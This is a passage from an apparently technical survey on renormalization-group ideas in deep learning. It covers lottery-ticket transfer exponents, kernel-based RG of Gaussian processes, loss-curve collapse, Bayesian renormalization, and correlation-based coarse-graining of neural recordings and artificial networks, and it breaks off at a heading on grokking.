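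The exponents also fit some finer results. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that it works best to copy early blocks when stretching a ticket and to drop late blocks when shrinking one. Suppose we stretch ResNet-32 to ResNet-44 and put each copy next to its original. If we copy the first two blocks of every stage, the differences in σ from a real ResNet-44 ticket add up to 0.62 over all three stages. Copying the last two blocks gives 0.82. When shrinking ResNet-56 to ResNet-32, dropping the last four blocks of each stage gives a total of 0.76, and dropping the first four gives 1.05. In both cases the better method has the smaller mismatch. This is the most encouraging evidence for the exponents, although the margins are modest and the transfer results came first. (In the first stage alone, the comparison for shrinking comes out the wrong way round.)

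### Predictions made before the transfer

Two student projects from 2023 did calculate the exponents first. Prideaux-Ghee and Hassan both used a pair of small networks that solve equations of motion, one for an oscillating mass and one for the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving around the centre of a galaxy. Each network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The oscillator network has two outputs and the Hénon–Heiles network has four, so moving a mask between them requires duplicating or halving the last layer.

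| Study | Network | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prideaux-Ghee, 5% per round | oscillator | 0.313 | −0.010 | 0.736 |
| Prideaux-Ghee, 5% per round | Hénon–Heiles | 0.375 | −0.012 | 0.630 |
| Hassan, 1% per round | oscillator | 2.478 | −0.171 | 5.245 |
| Hassan, 1% per round | Hénon–Heiles | 2.645 | −0.121 | 4.428 |

Within each study, the two networks have similar exponents. Both authors predicted that tickets would transfer, and found that they did in both directions. Prideaux-Ghee reports that transfer was weaker than in image networks and worked best when both networks solved their equations over a similar span of time. In Hassan's tests, tickets moved from the oscillator to the Hénon–Heiles network counted as winning only while at least 75% of the weights remained, which is very light pruning. Both authors compared the transferred masks with masks found directly on the target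 network, not with random masks of the same density, which might have done nearly as well.

The exponents are inconsistent between the two studies. σ is meant to remove the effect of the pruning rate, yet Hassan's values for the first and last layers are seven to eight times larger than Prideaux-Ghee's for the same two systems. Hassan's values also cannot describe a steady trend. With σ₃ = 5.245, the last layer's share of the total magnitude would grow 38-fold once half of the weights had been pruned. That layer holds 100 of the oscillator network's 2,650 weights, or 3.8%, so if its share started near that figure, it would end up above 100%.

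Hassan's error exponents were 7.2 for the oscillator and 36.0 for the Hénon–Heiles network, while Prideaux-Ghee found the two systems' exponents to be similar. In physics, a fivefold difference would put the systems in different universality classes, but Hassan's tickets still transferred. Either the fits are unreliable or the error exponent does not determine whether tickets transfer.

No published work since 2024 appears to have used block exponents to predict transfer in advance. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes a plan to coarse-grain the weight matrices of language models directly. Lu hoped that their singular values would flow to a universal distribution, which would predict how much pruning a model can take before it fails. Lu dropped the plan before running any experiments, judging that Redman and colleagues and others had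 already explored the idea. Lu had also considered testing whether the distribution is the same across model families, which is still worth testing. Other work, such as *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (Pesce, He and Caldarelli, 2026), treats the collapse of a heavily pruned network as a phase transition but does not test whether tickets transfer.

In *Man, Machine, and Mathematics*, Akshunna Dogra (2026), a co-author of the 2022 paper, calls the identification of relevant parameters "a fact of limited value" because it requires fully training the network at least once. Dogra still maintains that universality classes allow useful transfer of tickets between tasks.

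### What the tickets have in common

Redman and colleagues compare the distribution of weight among blocks across networks. This distribution contains very little information about what a network has learned. Shuffling all the surviving weights within each block would leave every M_i the same, but the network would almost certainly stop working. Two networks could therefore have identical exponents without sharing any features.

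Successful transfer is stronger evidence of shared structure than matching exponents, because it shows that the same sparse wiring can support two tasks. But the researchers measured the accuracy of the sparse networks and did not identify any features in them. The second network also learns new weights, so it may use the same connections to represent different things. A ticket normally includes its starting weights, so transferring it between tasks doesn't show that networks with different seeds would arrive at the same wiring, let alone the same features.

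## Removing the modes a network cannot learn from its data

Haggi-Mani and Rish ordered a network from fine to coarse by depth, and Redman and colleagues ordered it by the size of its weights. Several physicists, including Zohar Ringel, who co-wrote the mutual-information rule for magnets, derive the order from the data instead. They split the function a network computes into independent patterns, called modes, and remove the modes that the training set is too small to reveal. This is the most developed RG theory of trained networks. It averages over the modes it removes, whereas pruning deletes weights outright, and its latest version includes a genuine rescaling step.

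### Very wide networks as Gaussian processes

For a given input, the output of a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and random weights is a sum of N terms, one from each neuron. The terms are independent and follow the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum is close to Gaussian when N is large, as Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022) explain in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*. The argument also works for several inputs at once. If we show the same two photographs to many random networks, the pairs of outputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian for any set of inputs is called a Gaussian process.

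When the average output is zero, the covariance K(x, x′) between the outputs for x and x′, called the kernel, determines everything else about the process. Howard and colleagues conclude that widening a network simplifies the distribution over functions even though it adds parameters, because in the infinite-width limit the kernel fully determines that distribution.

An eigenmode φ_k is a pattern of outputs for which averaging K(x, x′)φ_k(x′) over x′ in the data distribution gives λ_kφ_k(x). The eigenvalue λ_k is the strength of that pattern in random networks. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally common, and their outputs each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.8. The mode with the same value on both inputs has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and the mode with opposite values has an eigenvalue of 0.1, so random networks of this kind mostly give the two inputs similar outputs. Real data has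 far more modes. The strong ones usually vary slowly from input to input, and the weak ones capture finer distinctions.

### Absorbing the unlearnable modes into the noise

Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, written with J. N. Howard, start from the standard way to fit a Gaussian process to data. There are P training examples, and their labels carry noise of variance κ, the ridge parameter, which sets how much disagreement with the labels the fit tolerates. If the target function contains an amount y_k of mode k, the average prediction contains

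f_k = y_k λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P).

In the two-input example with κ/P = 0.1, the network recovers 90% of what the two targets have in common and 50% of their difference. With ten times as much data, these figures rise to 99% and 91%. A mode counts as learnable when λ_k is larger than κ/P. A mode with λ_k far below κ/P behaves as if there were no data, so it is a natural candidate for removal.

The formula is exact only when P and κ are both very large. In a smaller training set, the weak modes disturb the strong ones. The sum of the weak modes varies so quickly across inputs that its values at different training examples are almost unrelated, so it affects the strong modes like independent noise on each label. Jefferson and colleagues remove the weak modes in thin shells, starting with the weakest. If the eigenvalues in a shell add up to δc, with δc much smaller than κ, averaging over the shell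 leaves the same fitting problem with κ + δc in place of κ. After many shells, κ has grown by the sum of the removed eigenvalues. As in the spin chain, a surviving parameter changes to compensate for what was removed. The flow stops at the first learnable mode, so the amount of data determines how far the coarse-graining goes.

Suppose that λ_k = 1/k² and the labels are noiseless. The eigenvalues beyond mode k add up to about 1/k, which is the effective noise. The flow reaches a learnable mode when 1/k² = (1/k)/P, or k = P. With a hundred examples, the network can therefore learn about a hundred modes, and the rest act as noise of variance 0.01. If the target follows the same power law, the squared error falls as 1/P, so doubling the data halves it. With a fixed κ, the error would fall only as 1/√P. Jefferson and colleagues present this as a rough argument, but it gives the same exponent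 that earlier theorists obtained by another method.

Earlier theory also contained the growing ridge parameter, but without a cutoff or a flow. The newer result is that when modes are not statistically independent, removing one adds more noise at some inputs than at others, so the ridge parameter becomes a function of the input. Jefferson and colleagues tested this using a kernel with two modes, x and x² − 1, and the target x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x. The target has no overlap with either mode, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Removing the second mode changes the weight given to errors at different inputs, which creates a small overlap with x. Fits to many random sets of 100 points showed the predicted departure from zero. The effect is tiny, with a slope of at most 0.03 for a target whose typical size is about 11.

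Greenspan and colleagues call this work a "concrete stepping-stone" towards notions of universality in deep learning, but it has no rescaling step, so it can't separate relevant departures from irrelevant ones.

### Adding the rescaling step

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, supply the missing half. They train networks by gradient descent with random noise and a penalty on large weights, until the statistics of the outputs stop changing. The strength of the noise is κ, and the average prediction is given by the same formula as before.

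They assume that the eigenvalues follow a power law, λ_k = k^−(1+α), which is roughly true of many real datasets. The boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes, where λ_k P = κ, then lies at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

For P/κ = 10,000, the boundary is at mode 100 if α = 1 and at about mode 2,150 if α = 0.2. (One sentence in the paper has learnable and unlearnable modes the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) The change from one side to the other is gradual:

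| Mode | Share learned, α = 1 | Share learned, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 14% |

Suppose there are 1,000 modes, α = 1 and P/κ = 10,000. The coarse-graining step removes modes 501 to 1,000. The rescaling step then doubles the label of each remaining mode, so that the labels again run up to 1,000, and changes the units of the outputs so that the eigenvalues again follow 1/k². In these units, the learnability boundary has moved from mode 100 to mode 200, and P/κ has risen from 10,000 to 40,000. In general, keeping one mode in ℓ multiplies P/κ by ℓ^(1+α). Because P/κ grows in this way, it is a relevant parameter, much like a magnet's distance from its critical temperature. The unlearnable modes correspond to the magnet at its critical temperature, because their fluctuations follow a power law with no characteristic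 scale.

### An interaction that joins every mode to every other

Without interactions, removing a mode leaves no trace on the rest. (The extra noise that Jefferson and colleagues found is absent here, because Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume strong regularisation and neglect differences between training sets.) So they add a quartic term, meaning one that depends on the fourth power of the error f − y. Such a term can come from a change to the loss or from finite width. Written in terms of modes, it is approximately

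PU [Σ (f_k − y_k)²]²,

where U is its strength. Because the whole sum is squared, an error in one mode affects the cost of an error in every other. If the removed modes leave a total squared error A, a further squared error ε in the remaining ones raises the square of the sum by about 2Aε. With a positive U, the removed modes therefore make the remaining errors more costly, which has the same effect as lowering κ.

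Physicists normally classify a coupling by its scaling dimension γ, a single number that means the coupling grows by a factor ℓ^γ under rescaling. The quartic term doesn't fit this classification because it pairs errors in the same mode, and neighbouring modes are one label apart. Relabelling stretches that gap to ℓ, so the term does not keep its form. If the paired errors are averages, which change smoothly from mode to mode, the stretched gap makes little difference and the contribution grows as ℓ^(2β), where β is defined by the target's squared amounts y_k², which fall as k^−(1+β). If the paired errors are random fluctuations, which are unrelated even between neighbouring modes, the contribution has one fewer factor of ℓ.

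Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, from 2β − 1 to 2β. An interaction is strictly relevant if its whole interval is above zero and strictly irrelevant if its whole interval is below zero. In the simplest case, β = 1 + α. With α = 0.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so each halving of the number of modes multiplies the contributions by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3.

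The same fixed gap rules out the kind of fixed point that makes magnets interesting. In a three-dimensional magnet, the quartic coupling grows away from the Gaussian fixed point until other terms in the flow balance it. It comes to rest at the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, which is where the exponent of 0.326 that fluids and magnets share comes from. For the network, the flow of U has the form

ℓ dU/dℓ = 2βU − U²(a/ℓ + b),

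where a and b depend on the data and on the current value of P/κ. The ℓ on the right-hand side means that the rule itself changes from step to step. A value of U at which the two terms cancel now will generally not be a resting place a few steps later. The balance also occurs at values of U so large that the approximation, which assumes a small U, no longer holds. In practice the first term dominates and U keeps growing. What remains is the Gaussian fixed point, with no interaction and P/κ = 0, and this is simply the Gaussian process of the untrained network.

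### What the simulations tested

The networks in the simulations were linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, trained with a quartic term in the loss. The data was synthetic, with power laws set to α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, and U was 0.05. Each model ran for 50 million steps. The RG prediction was closer to the average error in each mode than either alternative, ignoring the interaction or treating it as a first-order correction. It also predicted the variance of the errors better. It was least accurate for modes near the learnability boundary, where Peraza Coppola and colleagues expected it to be less accurate because fluctuations matter most there.

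At β = 0.3 the scaling interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so it isn't enough to classify the interaction. When β differs from 1 + α, the overall size of the fluctuations also changes with scale, so they had to solve the full flow equations.

A second test used the flow to relate two training sets. With 1,000 examples and κ = 3.98, the boundary was at mode 100. Cutting the set to 500 examples, with the other settings unchanged, made the errors larger. Peraza Coppola and colleagues then calculated the κ and U that result from removing half of the larger system's modes, and undid the rescaling. A model trained on 500 examples with these new settings matched the larger system's errors, mode by mode. Most of this match follows from the original formula, in which only the ratio P/κ appears. Without an interaction, the procedure would halve κ. The researchers concede that the match depended heavily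 on strong regularisation.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues did not train a network on real data. For the one real dataset they used, CIFAR-10 (the collection of small photographs that Redman and colleagues used), they checked that the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law and that the modes overlap about as much as random vectors would. Their simulations also do not test the effect of finite width. They calculated that finite width gives a negative U in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, but the simulated U was positive.

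### More data, more alike

More data makes more modes learnable, so the flow removes fewer modes before it reaches the boundary, and U grows over fewer steps. When β = 1 + α, the interaction strength at the boundary falls as 1/P. Two networks that differ in U can therefore behave differently on a small training set and nearly identically on a large one. In the limit of infinite data, both behave like the same Gaussian process with no interaction. This is universality in the proper RG sense, because the difference in U fades for a calculable reason.

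This convergence can be very slow, though. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the leading effect of the interaction on the loss, relative to the loss itself, eventually shrinks as P^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times more data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues accept that deviations may be significant for any realistic training set. They also compare calculated learning curves only with each other, not with results from simulated networks, and their approximation doesn't distinguish training error from test error.

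The shared limit also requires a shared kernel, because two architectures with different kernels would approach different Gaussian processes. If their eigenvalues and targets followed the same power laws, they would have the same learning exponents, but their modes could be quite different.

For the search for universal features, the larger problem is that networks in this limit learn no features, as Roberts and Yaida also found at infinite width. Papers in this area often call the eigenmodes "features", but the architecture and the distribution of inputs fix them before training starts. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) proves this for one infinite-width limit, in which the solution depends on a kernel that the training labels do not influence. Training only decides how much of each fixed mode appears in the output. (The ordering by eigenvalue also says how easily data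 reveals a mode, and a weak mode can still matter for behaviour.)

Simon and colleagues describe a line of work that moves away from this limit by treating the Gaussian process as a solvable reference point and reintroducing finite width to study how features adapt to data. The quartic term is a first step in that direction. Peraza Coppola and colleagues cite evidence that kernel fluctuations capture the leading effects of feature learning in many architectures, and they expect their qualitative conclusions to carry over. But their flow keeps only the quartic term, drops the six-fold interaction that the RG step generates, and assumes that U is small.

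I doubt that a larger U would be enough to describe strong feature learning. Training would then reshape the kernel, so a mode that was weak at the start could end up strong, and removing it early would discard something the network would have learned. The order from fine to coarse would depend on the outcome of training and might differ between two seeds. In the theory, the Gaussian fixed point also stops being a safe large-data limit if β is negative, meaning that much of the target lies in weak modes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding about two-layer linear networks, where feature learning changes the learning exponent for exactly such targets.

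### Loss curves that collapse onto one another

Real training provides better evidence for a different kind of universality, in the course of learning. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and records of chess games, and seven-layer networks on a synthetic task. They trained each model for roughly the number of steps that gives the lowest loss for the amount of computation used, so larger models trained for longer.

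They then rescaled each loss curve, measuring time as a fraction x of the full training run and replacing the loss L with (L − L₀)/(L_final − L₀), where L₀ is an estimate of the loss that no model could get below. The rescaled curves for all model sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the differences between model sizes became smaller than the differences between seeds at a single size, in some cases for the last half of the run. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It happens partly because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels random variation that persists through a run.

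A short calculation accounts for the collapse when the learning rate is constant. Suppose a model with p parameters has loss L₀ + t^−μ + p^−ν after t training tokens, in suitable units. The best use of a fixed amount of computing power then satisfies μt^−μ = νp^−ν, so at the end of training the two terms always stand in the same ratio, r = ν/μ. The rescaled curve becomes

(r x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1),

and p has dropped out. Qiu and colleagues use a separate model of training noise to explain why the collapse survives other learning-rate schedules, whose curves are not simple power laws.

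The collapse is sensitive to how the models are scaled up. Using the same learning rate for every width broke it, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. So did lengthening training too quickly with model size, as p^1.2 instead of p^1.02. The collapse is therefore a useful check on a series of training runs. But its universality is narrow, because each learning-rate schedule has its own curve and only different sizes of one architecture on one task are compared. The explanation uses power laws but no coarse-graining, and the curves measure only the loss, not the features.

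### Ordering parameters without distance

The kernel theory orders modes from fine to coarse by eigenvalue, but other orderings are possible. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that deep learning lacks a precise notion of scale, "let alone a canonical" one. Their eigenvalue order depends on the data as well as the architecture, so networks trained on different data may have different modes. The theory also lacks locality. In a magnet's field theory, the quartic term couples the field to itself at a single point, whereas in the network it couples the error on one input to the error on every other, however different the inputs are.

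Erbin and colleagues show how much choice this leaves, even for untrained networks with one hidden layer. A network's inputs can be anything, so there may be no reason for similar inputs to interact more strongly, or for the network to treat all input coordinates alike. They construct one flow that coarsens the resolution of the data and another that changes σ_W, the spread of the random weights. For the special activation function they use, the kernel depends on inputs only through σ_W times the distance between them. Doubling σ_W therefore has the same effect on the kernel as doubling the distances between inputs, apart from an overall factor.

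*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) orders a model's parameters by Fisher information, so it needs no distance between inputs. Fisher information measures how much a small change in a parameter alters the model's predictions. T observations determine a parameter with Fisher information I to within about 1/√(TI). With 100 observations, that is ±0.01 if I = 100 and ±1 if I = 0.01. Parameters with large I are called stiff, and those with small I are called sloppy. Bayesian renormalisation reverses learning by discarding observations. Uncertainty then grows fastest along the sloppy directions, and models that differ only along those directions become impossible to tell apart.

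In physical systems, this order agrees with the usual one. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) finds that coarse-graining preserves the Fisher information about relevant directions, and *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) describes how distances between models shrink along irrelevant ones. Jefferson and colleagues point out, however, that the flow runs in the opposite direction to the kernel theory's. Discarding data leads back towards a random network, so the least learnable modes survive longest.

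Berman and colleagues tried the idea on one small network, an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. After training, they calculated the Fisher information of each of the 15,680 weights in the compressing half and deleted those below a cutoff. They could delete more than half with little effect on the reconstructions. Up to a cutoff of about 0.1, where the distribution of Fisher values has a gap, this did less damage than deleting weights at random or deleting the smallest ones. At slightly higher cutoffs, it did more damage than deleting the smallest. Berman and colleagues expected this, because the method had started to remove relevant weights. The result still counts against the ranking above the gap, because a correct ranking should first remove the weights whose loss does the least damage. Below the gap, some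 of the deleted weights probably belong to pixels near the edge of the image, which are black for almost every digit.

The experiment is also much simpler than the theory. It deletes weights without averaging over them or adjusting the remaining weights, and it has no rescaling step. It treats each weight separately, although sloppy directions are often combinations of weights. If a prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, each weight appears important on its own, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) extends the scheme to the distributions over functions that random networks produce.

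Berman and colleagues propose defining a universality class as all the models whose predictions agree to within the precision the available data allows, though they did not compare separately trained networks. By their definition, two networks that compute the same outputs from entirely different internal features belong to the same class.

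## Merging the most correlated units

The kernel theory could order a network's modes because it had a formula for their eigenvalues. Another method, from neuroscience, decides what to merge using only a record of when each unit was active. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the problem for artificial networks, which is that blocks are made of neighbours but hidden neurons have no positions. Neuroscientists face much the same problem. Neurons in a brain have positions, but their connections can span thousands of cells, so distance is a poor guide to which ones act together.

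In *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (2018), Leenoy Meshulam, William Bialek and colleagues grouped neurons by correlation instead of distance. They used recordings of more than 1,000 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track, and counted each neuron as active (1) or silent (0) in each short time window. They paired the two neurons whose activity was most strongly correlated and added their activities together, then did the same with the most correlated pair among the rest, until every neuron had a partner. They normalised each sum so that its average nonzero value was 1. This halved the number of variables. They then recalculated the correlations and repeated the process. After k rounds, each variable is the summed activity of a cluster of K = 2^k neurons.

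Each merger keeps the sum of two units' activities and drops their difference. If one unit responds to French text and another to French legal text, the merged unit no longer distinguishes the two. Physicists call the method a phenomenological RG because it follows the statistics of the clusters rather than the flow of couplings, which it doesn't have.

### How the variance grows

Suppose two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is c. Their sum has variance 2(1 + c). Merging independent units (c = 0) therefore doubles the variance each time, so it grows in proportion to K. Merging identical units (c = 1) quadruples it, so it grows as K². If the merged pairs have the same correlation at every scale, the variance grows as K^α, with

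α = 1 + log₂(1 + c).

In one hippocampal recording, α was 1.40 ± 0.06 over more than two orders of magnitude in K, which corresponds to c ≈ 0.32 at every round. A cluster of 256 neurons then has about 2,350 times the variance of a single neuron, compared with 256 times for independent neurons and 65,536 times for identical ones. Such a steady c is unusual because weak correlations would normally fade as clusters grow, bringing α down to 1, and a single influence common to all neurons would push α up to 2.

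Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, review three other quantities that follow power laws in the same data:

- The probability that a whole cluster is silent falls as exp(−aK^β). Independent neurons give β = 1, and the hippocampus gave 0.88 ± 0.01. If each neuron is silent 95% of the time, a cluster of 256 independent neurons is silent in one window out of about 500,000. With β = 0.88, it is one in about 850.
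- The covariance matrix of the neurons in a cluster has eigenvalues that fall with their rank as (K/rank)^μ, with μ = 0.71 ± 0.06. For independent neurons with equal variances the eigenvalues would all be equal.
- Larger clusters fluctuate more slowly. Their correlation time grows as K^z with z = 0.16 ± 0.02, which makes a cluster of 256 only about 2.4 times slower than a single neuron.

The distribution of nonzero cluster activity also settled into a fixed shape with an exponential tail. If the neurons had been independent, it would have approached a Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. A second version of the method, which filters out the covariance modes with the smallest variance instead of merging pairs, also led to a fixed non-Gaussian distribution.

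### The same exponents across the brain

*Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity* (Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz, 2021) applied the pairing procedure to electrode recordings from 16 areas of the mouse brain. The exponents averaged α = 1.38 ± 0.08, β = 0.79 ± 0.03, μ = 0.84 ± 0.14 and z = 0.21 ± 0.04, and hardly changed between rest and a task. Meshulam and Bialek also report that the variance grows as a power law in worms, flies, zebrafish and macaques. The method is still in use, for example in *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026).

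The exponents agree more closely within the original experiments than between those experiments and later work. Across three mice in the original experiments, β was 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.015. Morales and colleagues, using different equipment, measured 0.78 in the same part of the hippocampus. They call the exponents "quasi-universal", a fair term for values that are similar but not equal.

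### Random networks and reservoirs

Work on artificial networks is much less advanced. Morales, di Santo and Muñoz (2023), in *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the pairing procedure on a simulated network of 1,024 linear units with random connections and noisy input. A parameter g sets the strength of the connections, and disturbances die out only if g is below 1. At g = 0.2 and 0.6, α was about 1, as for independent units. At g = 0.95, close to the edge of instability, it was 1.38, the same as the average across brain areas. Their 2021 paper gives 1.28 for the same model at the same g, so the match may be partly luck. The network was not trained on any task. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018) had already reported that generic recurrent networks show no such scaling, which fits with the need to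 tune g.

Morales and colleagues also trained a network in their 2023 paper, but did not run the pairing procedure on it. They used an echo state network, in which a "reservoir" of units with fixed random connections processes the input and training adjusts only the output layer. They fed it images one column of pixels at a time, varied the strength of the internal connections and of the input, and measured how fast the eigenvalues of the reservoir's covariance matrix fell with rank. The exponent of this decay was about 1 near the edge of instability, as in the visual cortex of mice shown the same natural images. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits peaked just below the edge.

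The error bars came from ten random reservoirs, so the result does not depend on one seed. But the reservoirs had not learned their internal connections, and the main comparison was with mice. *The Dynamics of Neural Codes in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Barrios Morales, 2024), a thesis by the first author of both papers, also studies reservoirs whose units change under biologically inspired learning rules, and how those rules affect time-series forecasting. Its RG analysis is in the chapter on the brain.

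No published work appears to have applied the pairing procedure to a trained deep network or a language model, or to have compared the resulting exponents between networks trained with different seeds or data.

### Hidden inputs instead of a critical point

In a magnet, power laws at every scale and a non-Gaussian fixed distribution would be good evidence of a critical point. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, reproduced them with 1,024 simulated neurons that do not interact at all. Every neuron responds, with its own random weights, to the same ten slowly varying inputs, which stand for things like arousal or head position. Half of the neurons also respond to the animal's place on the track. Neurons without interactions cannot have a collective phase transition, yet the exponents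 came out close to the measured ones:

| Exponent | Independent units | Hippocampus, one recording | 16 mouse areas | Uncoupled units with hidden inputs | Random linear network, g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (variance) | 1 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.28 or 1.38 |
| β (silence) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | not applicable |
| μ (eigenvalues) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| z (correlation time) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

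The scaling required about five or more hidden inputs, and most neurons had to respond to them. Responses to place alone did not produce it. Within those limits, the scaling held across wide changes in the other parameters, so it needed no fine-tuning. Morrell and colleagues predict the same signatures in any sparsely active system driven by several hidden processes, including human-made systems. A follow-up, *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg, 2023), found that the same model also produces avalanches with power-law sizes and durations, another common sign of criticality.

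Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan (2020), in *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group*, tested the method on a system with a known critical point. In the contact process, active sites on a lattice activate their neighbours at rate λ and switch off at a fixed rate. Activity dies out below λ ≈ 1.65 and persists above it. At the critical point the method worked well, giving μ = 0.63 where theory predicts about 0.6. But when λ was 10% above its critical value, the variance and the probability of silence still followed power laws, with exponents between the critical values and those for independent units. The eigenvalues and correlation times no longer scaled convincingly, and the distribution obtained by filtering modes became Gaussian.

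That last test fails in another example from Nicoletti and colleagues, in which all neurons fire with the same probability, redrawn at random at every moment. Any two neurons have a correlation of 1/3, so the first merger gives an exponent of 1.4, as in the hippocampus. The exponent then climbs with every doubling and is almost 2 by the eighth, so the pairing procedure correctly finds no power law. Filtering modes, however, gives a non-Gaussian distribution although the system is not critical. Nicoletti and colleagues conclude that the signatures are necessary for criticality but not sufficient, and that one has to check all of them together.

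### Bialek's replies

Meshulam and Bialek agree that the full range of behaviours matters, and say that examining that range identified the critical point of the contact process unambiguously. They resist the hidden-input explanation more strongly because, in their view, it gives only approximate scaling and doesn't explain why exponents should agree between animals, let alone species. They also argue that a few hidden inputs leave a gap between the covariance eigenvalues of the modes they drive and those of the other modes, which rules out a precise power law. In the one concrete case they could test, with position on the track as the only hidden variable, the scaling broke down at clusters of around 18 neurons.

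The argument about the gap is good and suggests a direct test. The argument from precision is weaker than it looks. The model's β of 0.84 differs from the original 0.88 by more than the error bars, although Morrell and colleagues describe the two as agreeing, but the two sets of hippocampal recordings differ from each other by even more. Morrell and colleagues also found that position alone is not enough, since their model needs several hidden inputs.

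Meshulam and Bialek call the choice between interacting neurons and hidden variables a "false dichotomy". Summing over hidden variables creates couplings between the visible ones, as it did in the Boltzmann machines, and one can rewrite couplings as hidden variables. It is impossible to tell from the activity alone whether a hidden variable comes from outside the network or arises within it.

Similar fitted models can also be weak evidence that the systems themselves are similar. In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) fitted a simple Ising model, in which all pairs of neurons interact equally, to 146 recordings from mice. They fitted its two parameters, a field h that favours silence and a coupling λ, to match the mean activity and the total strength of correlations in each recording. Both measurements varied widely across the recordings, yet all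 the fitted models were close to a phase transition at h = 0.

Much of this convergence comes from the number of neurons. If 5% of a population's neurons are active on average and correlations make the variance of the total activity about 26 times what independent neurons would give, Carcamo and Lynn's formula gives an h of −0.023 for 100 neurons and −0.0005 for 10,000. Many different populations therefore approach the transition because the recordings get larger. The correlations are still essential, since the fitted models moved away from the transition when Carcamo and Lynn shuffled each neuron's activity.

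### Controls for a trained network

Units in the same layer of a feedforward network certainly share an input. They have no connections with one another, and each is a fixed function of the input, so they are correlated only because the input varies. The model of Morrell and colleagues is a layer of an untrained network, in which each unit's chance of being active is a smooth step function of a randomly weighted sum of its inputs. Exponents like those of the hippocampus can therefore arise without any learning. If two networks trained on the same dataset had the same exponents, the structure of that dataset might be the whole reason.

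Recordings from the visual cortex of mice suggest that the exponents depend on the input data. Morales and colleagues (2021) split the neural activity of mice viewing images into a part that repeated whenever the same images were shown and a background part that did not. The familiar exponents came mainly from the background. In the repeated part, μ was higher and depended on how complex the images were. A network without internal noise has no background part, so its exponents may well change from one dataset to another.

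Shuffling is the easiest control, but it cannot distinguish between the explanations for the scaling. Morales and colleagues showed that three kinds of shuffling destroy the scaling in all 16 areas. The same shuffles would also destroy it in a model with hidden inputs, because they remove all correlations, whatever their source.

An untrained copy of the network is more informative. It has the same architecture and sees the same inputs, so learning is not needed to explain any exponent the two networks share. One could then vary the dataset and the seed separately to see which of them the remaining differences depend on.

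The third control is a surrogate, a set of uncoupled units driven by a few hidden variables and fitted to the trained network's activity. Here the choice of measurement is important. The variance of a sum depends only on the variances and correlations of its parts, so α and μ follow entirely from the original covariance matrix. Any surrogate that matches this matrix will reproduce both exponents automatically. A real test would have to use the probability of silence or the shape of the distribution, or ask how many hidden variables the match requires. (Some measurements need adapting. Units with smooth activation functions are rarely exactly silent, and correlation time has no meaning for a set of images in no particular order.)

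These controls could show that training produces a particular exponent, but not which features the networks share. Identifying shared features would require comparing the clusters themselves, for instance by showing two networks the same inputs and checking whether each cluster in one has a counterpart with similar activity in the other. This comparison depends on the choice of units. If networks with different seeds learn the same features only up to a rotation, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues, their individual neurons will have different correlations and the procedure will merge them differently. The rotation would not change the eigenvalues of a whole layer's covariance matrix. Correlation is also just one possible substitute for distance, and one can instead merge units by how strongly they interact in the loss.

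## Merging hidden neurons in a network that learns modular addition

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026), Min Chen and colleagues merge trained neurons according to how strongly they interact in the loss. They place the neurons on a line, combine neighbours as Kadanoff combined spins, and derive five critical exponents. Direct measurements of these exponents differ from the derived values by 1.2% to 9.7%. The network is small, and it learns a single task, modular addition, in an unusual way.

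### Grokking

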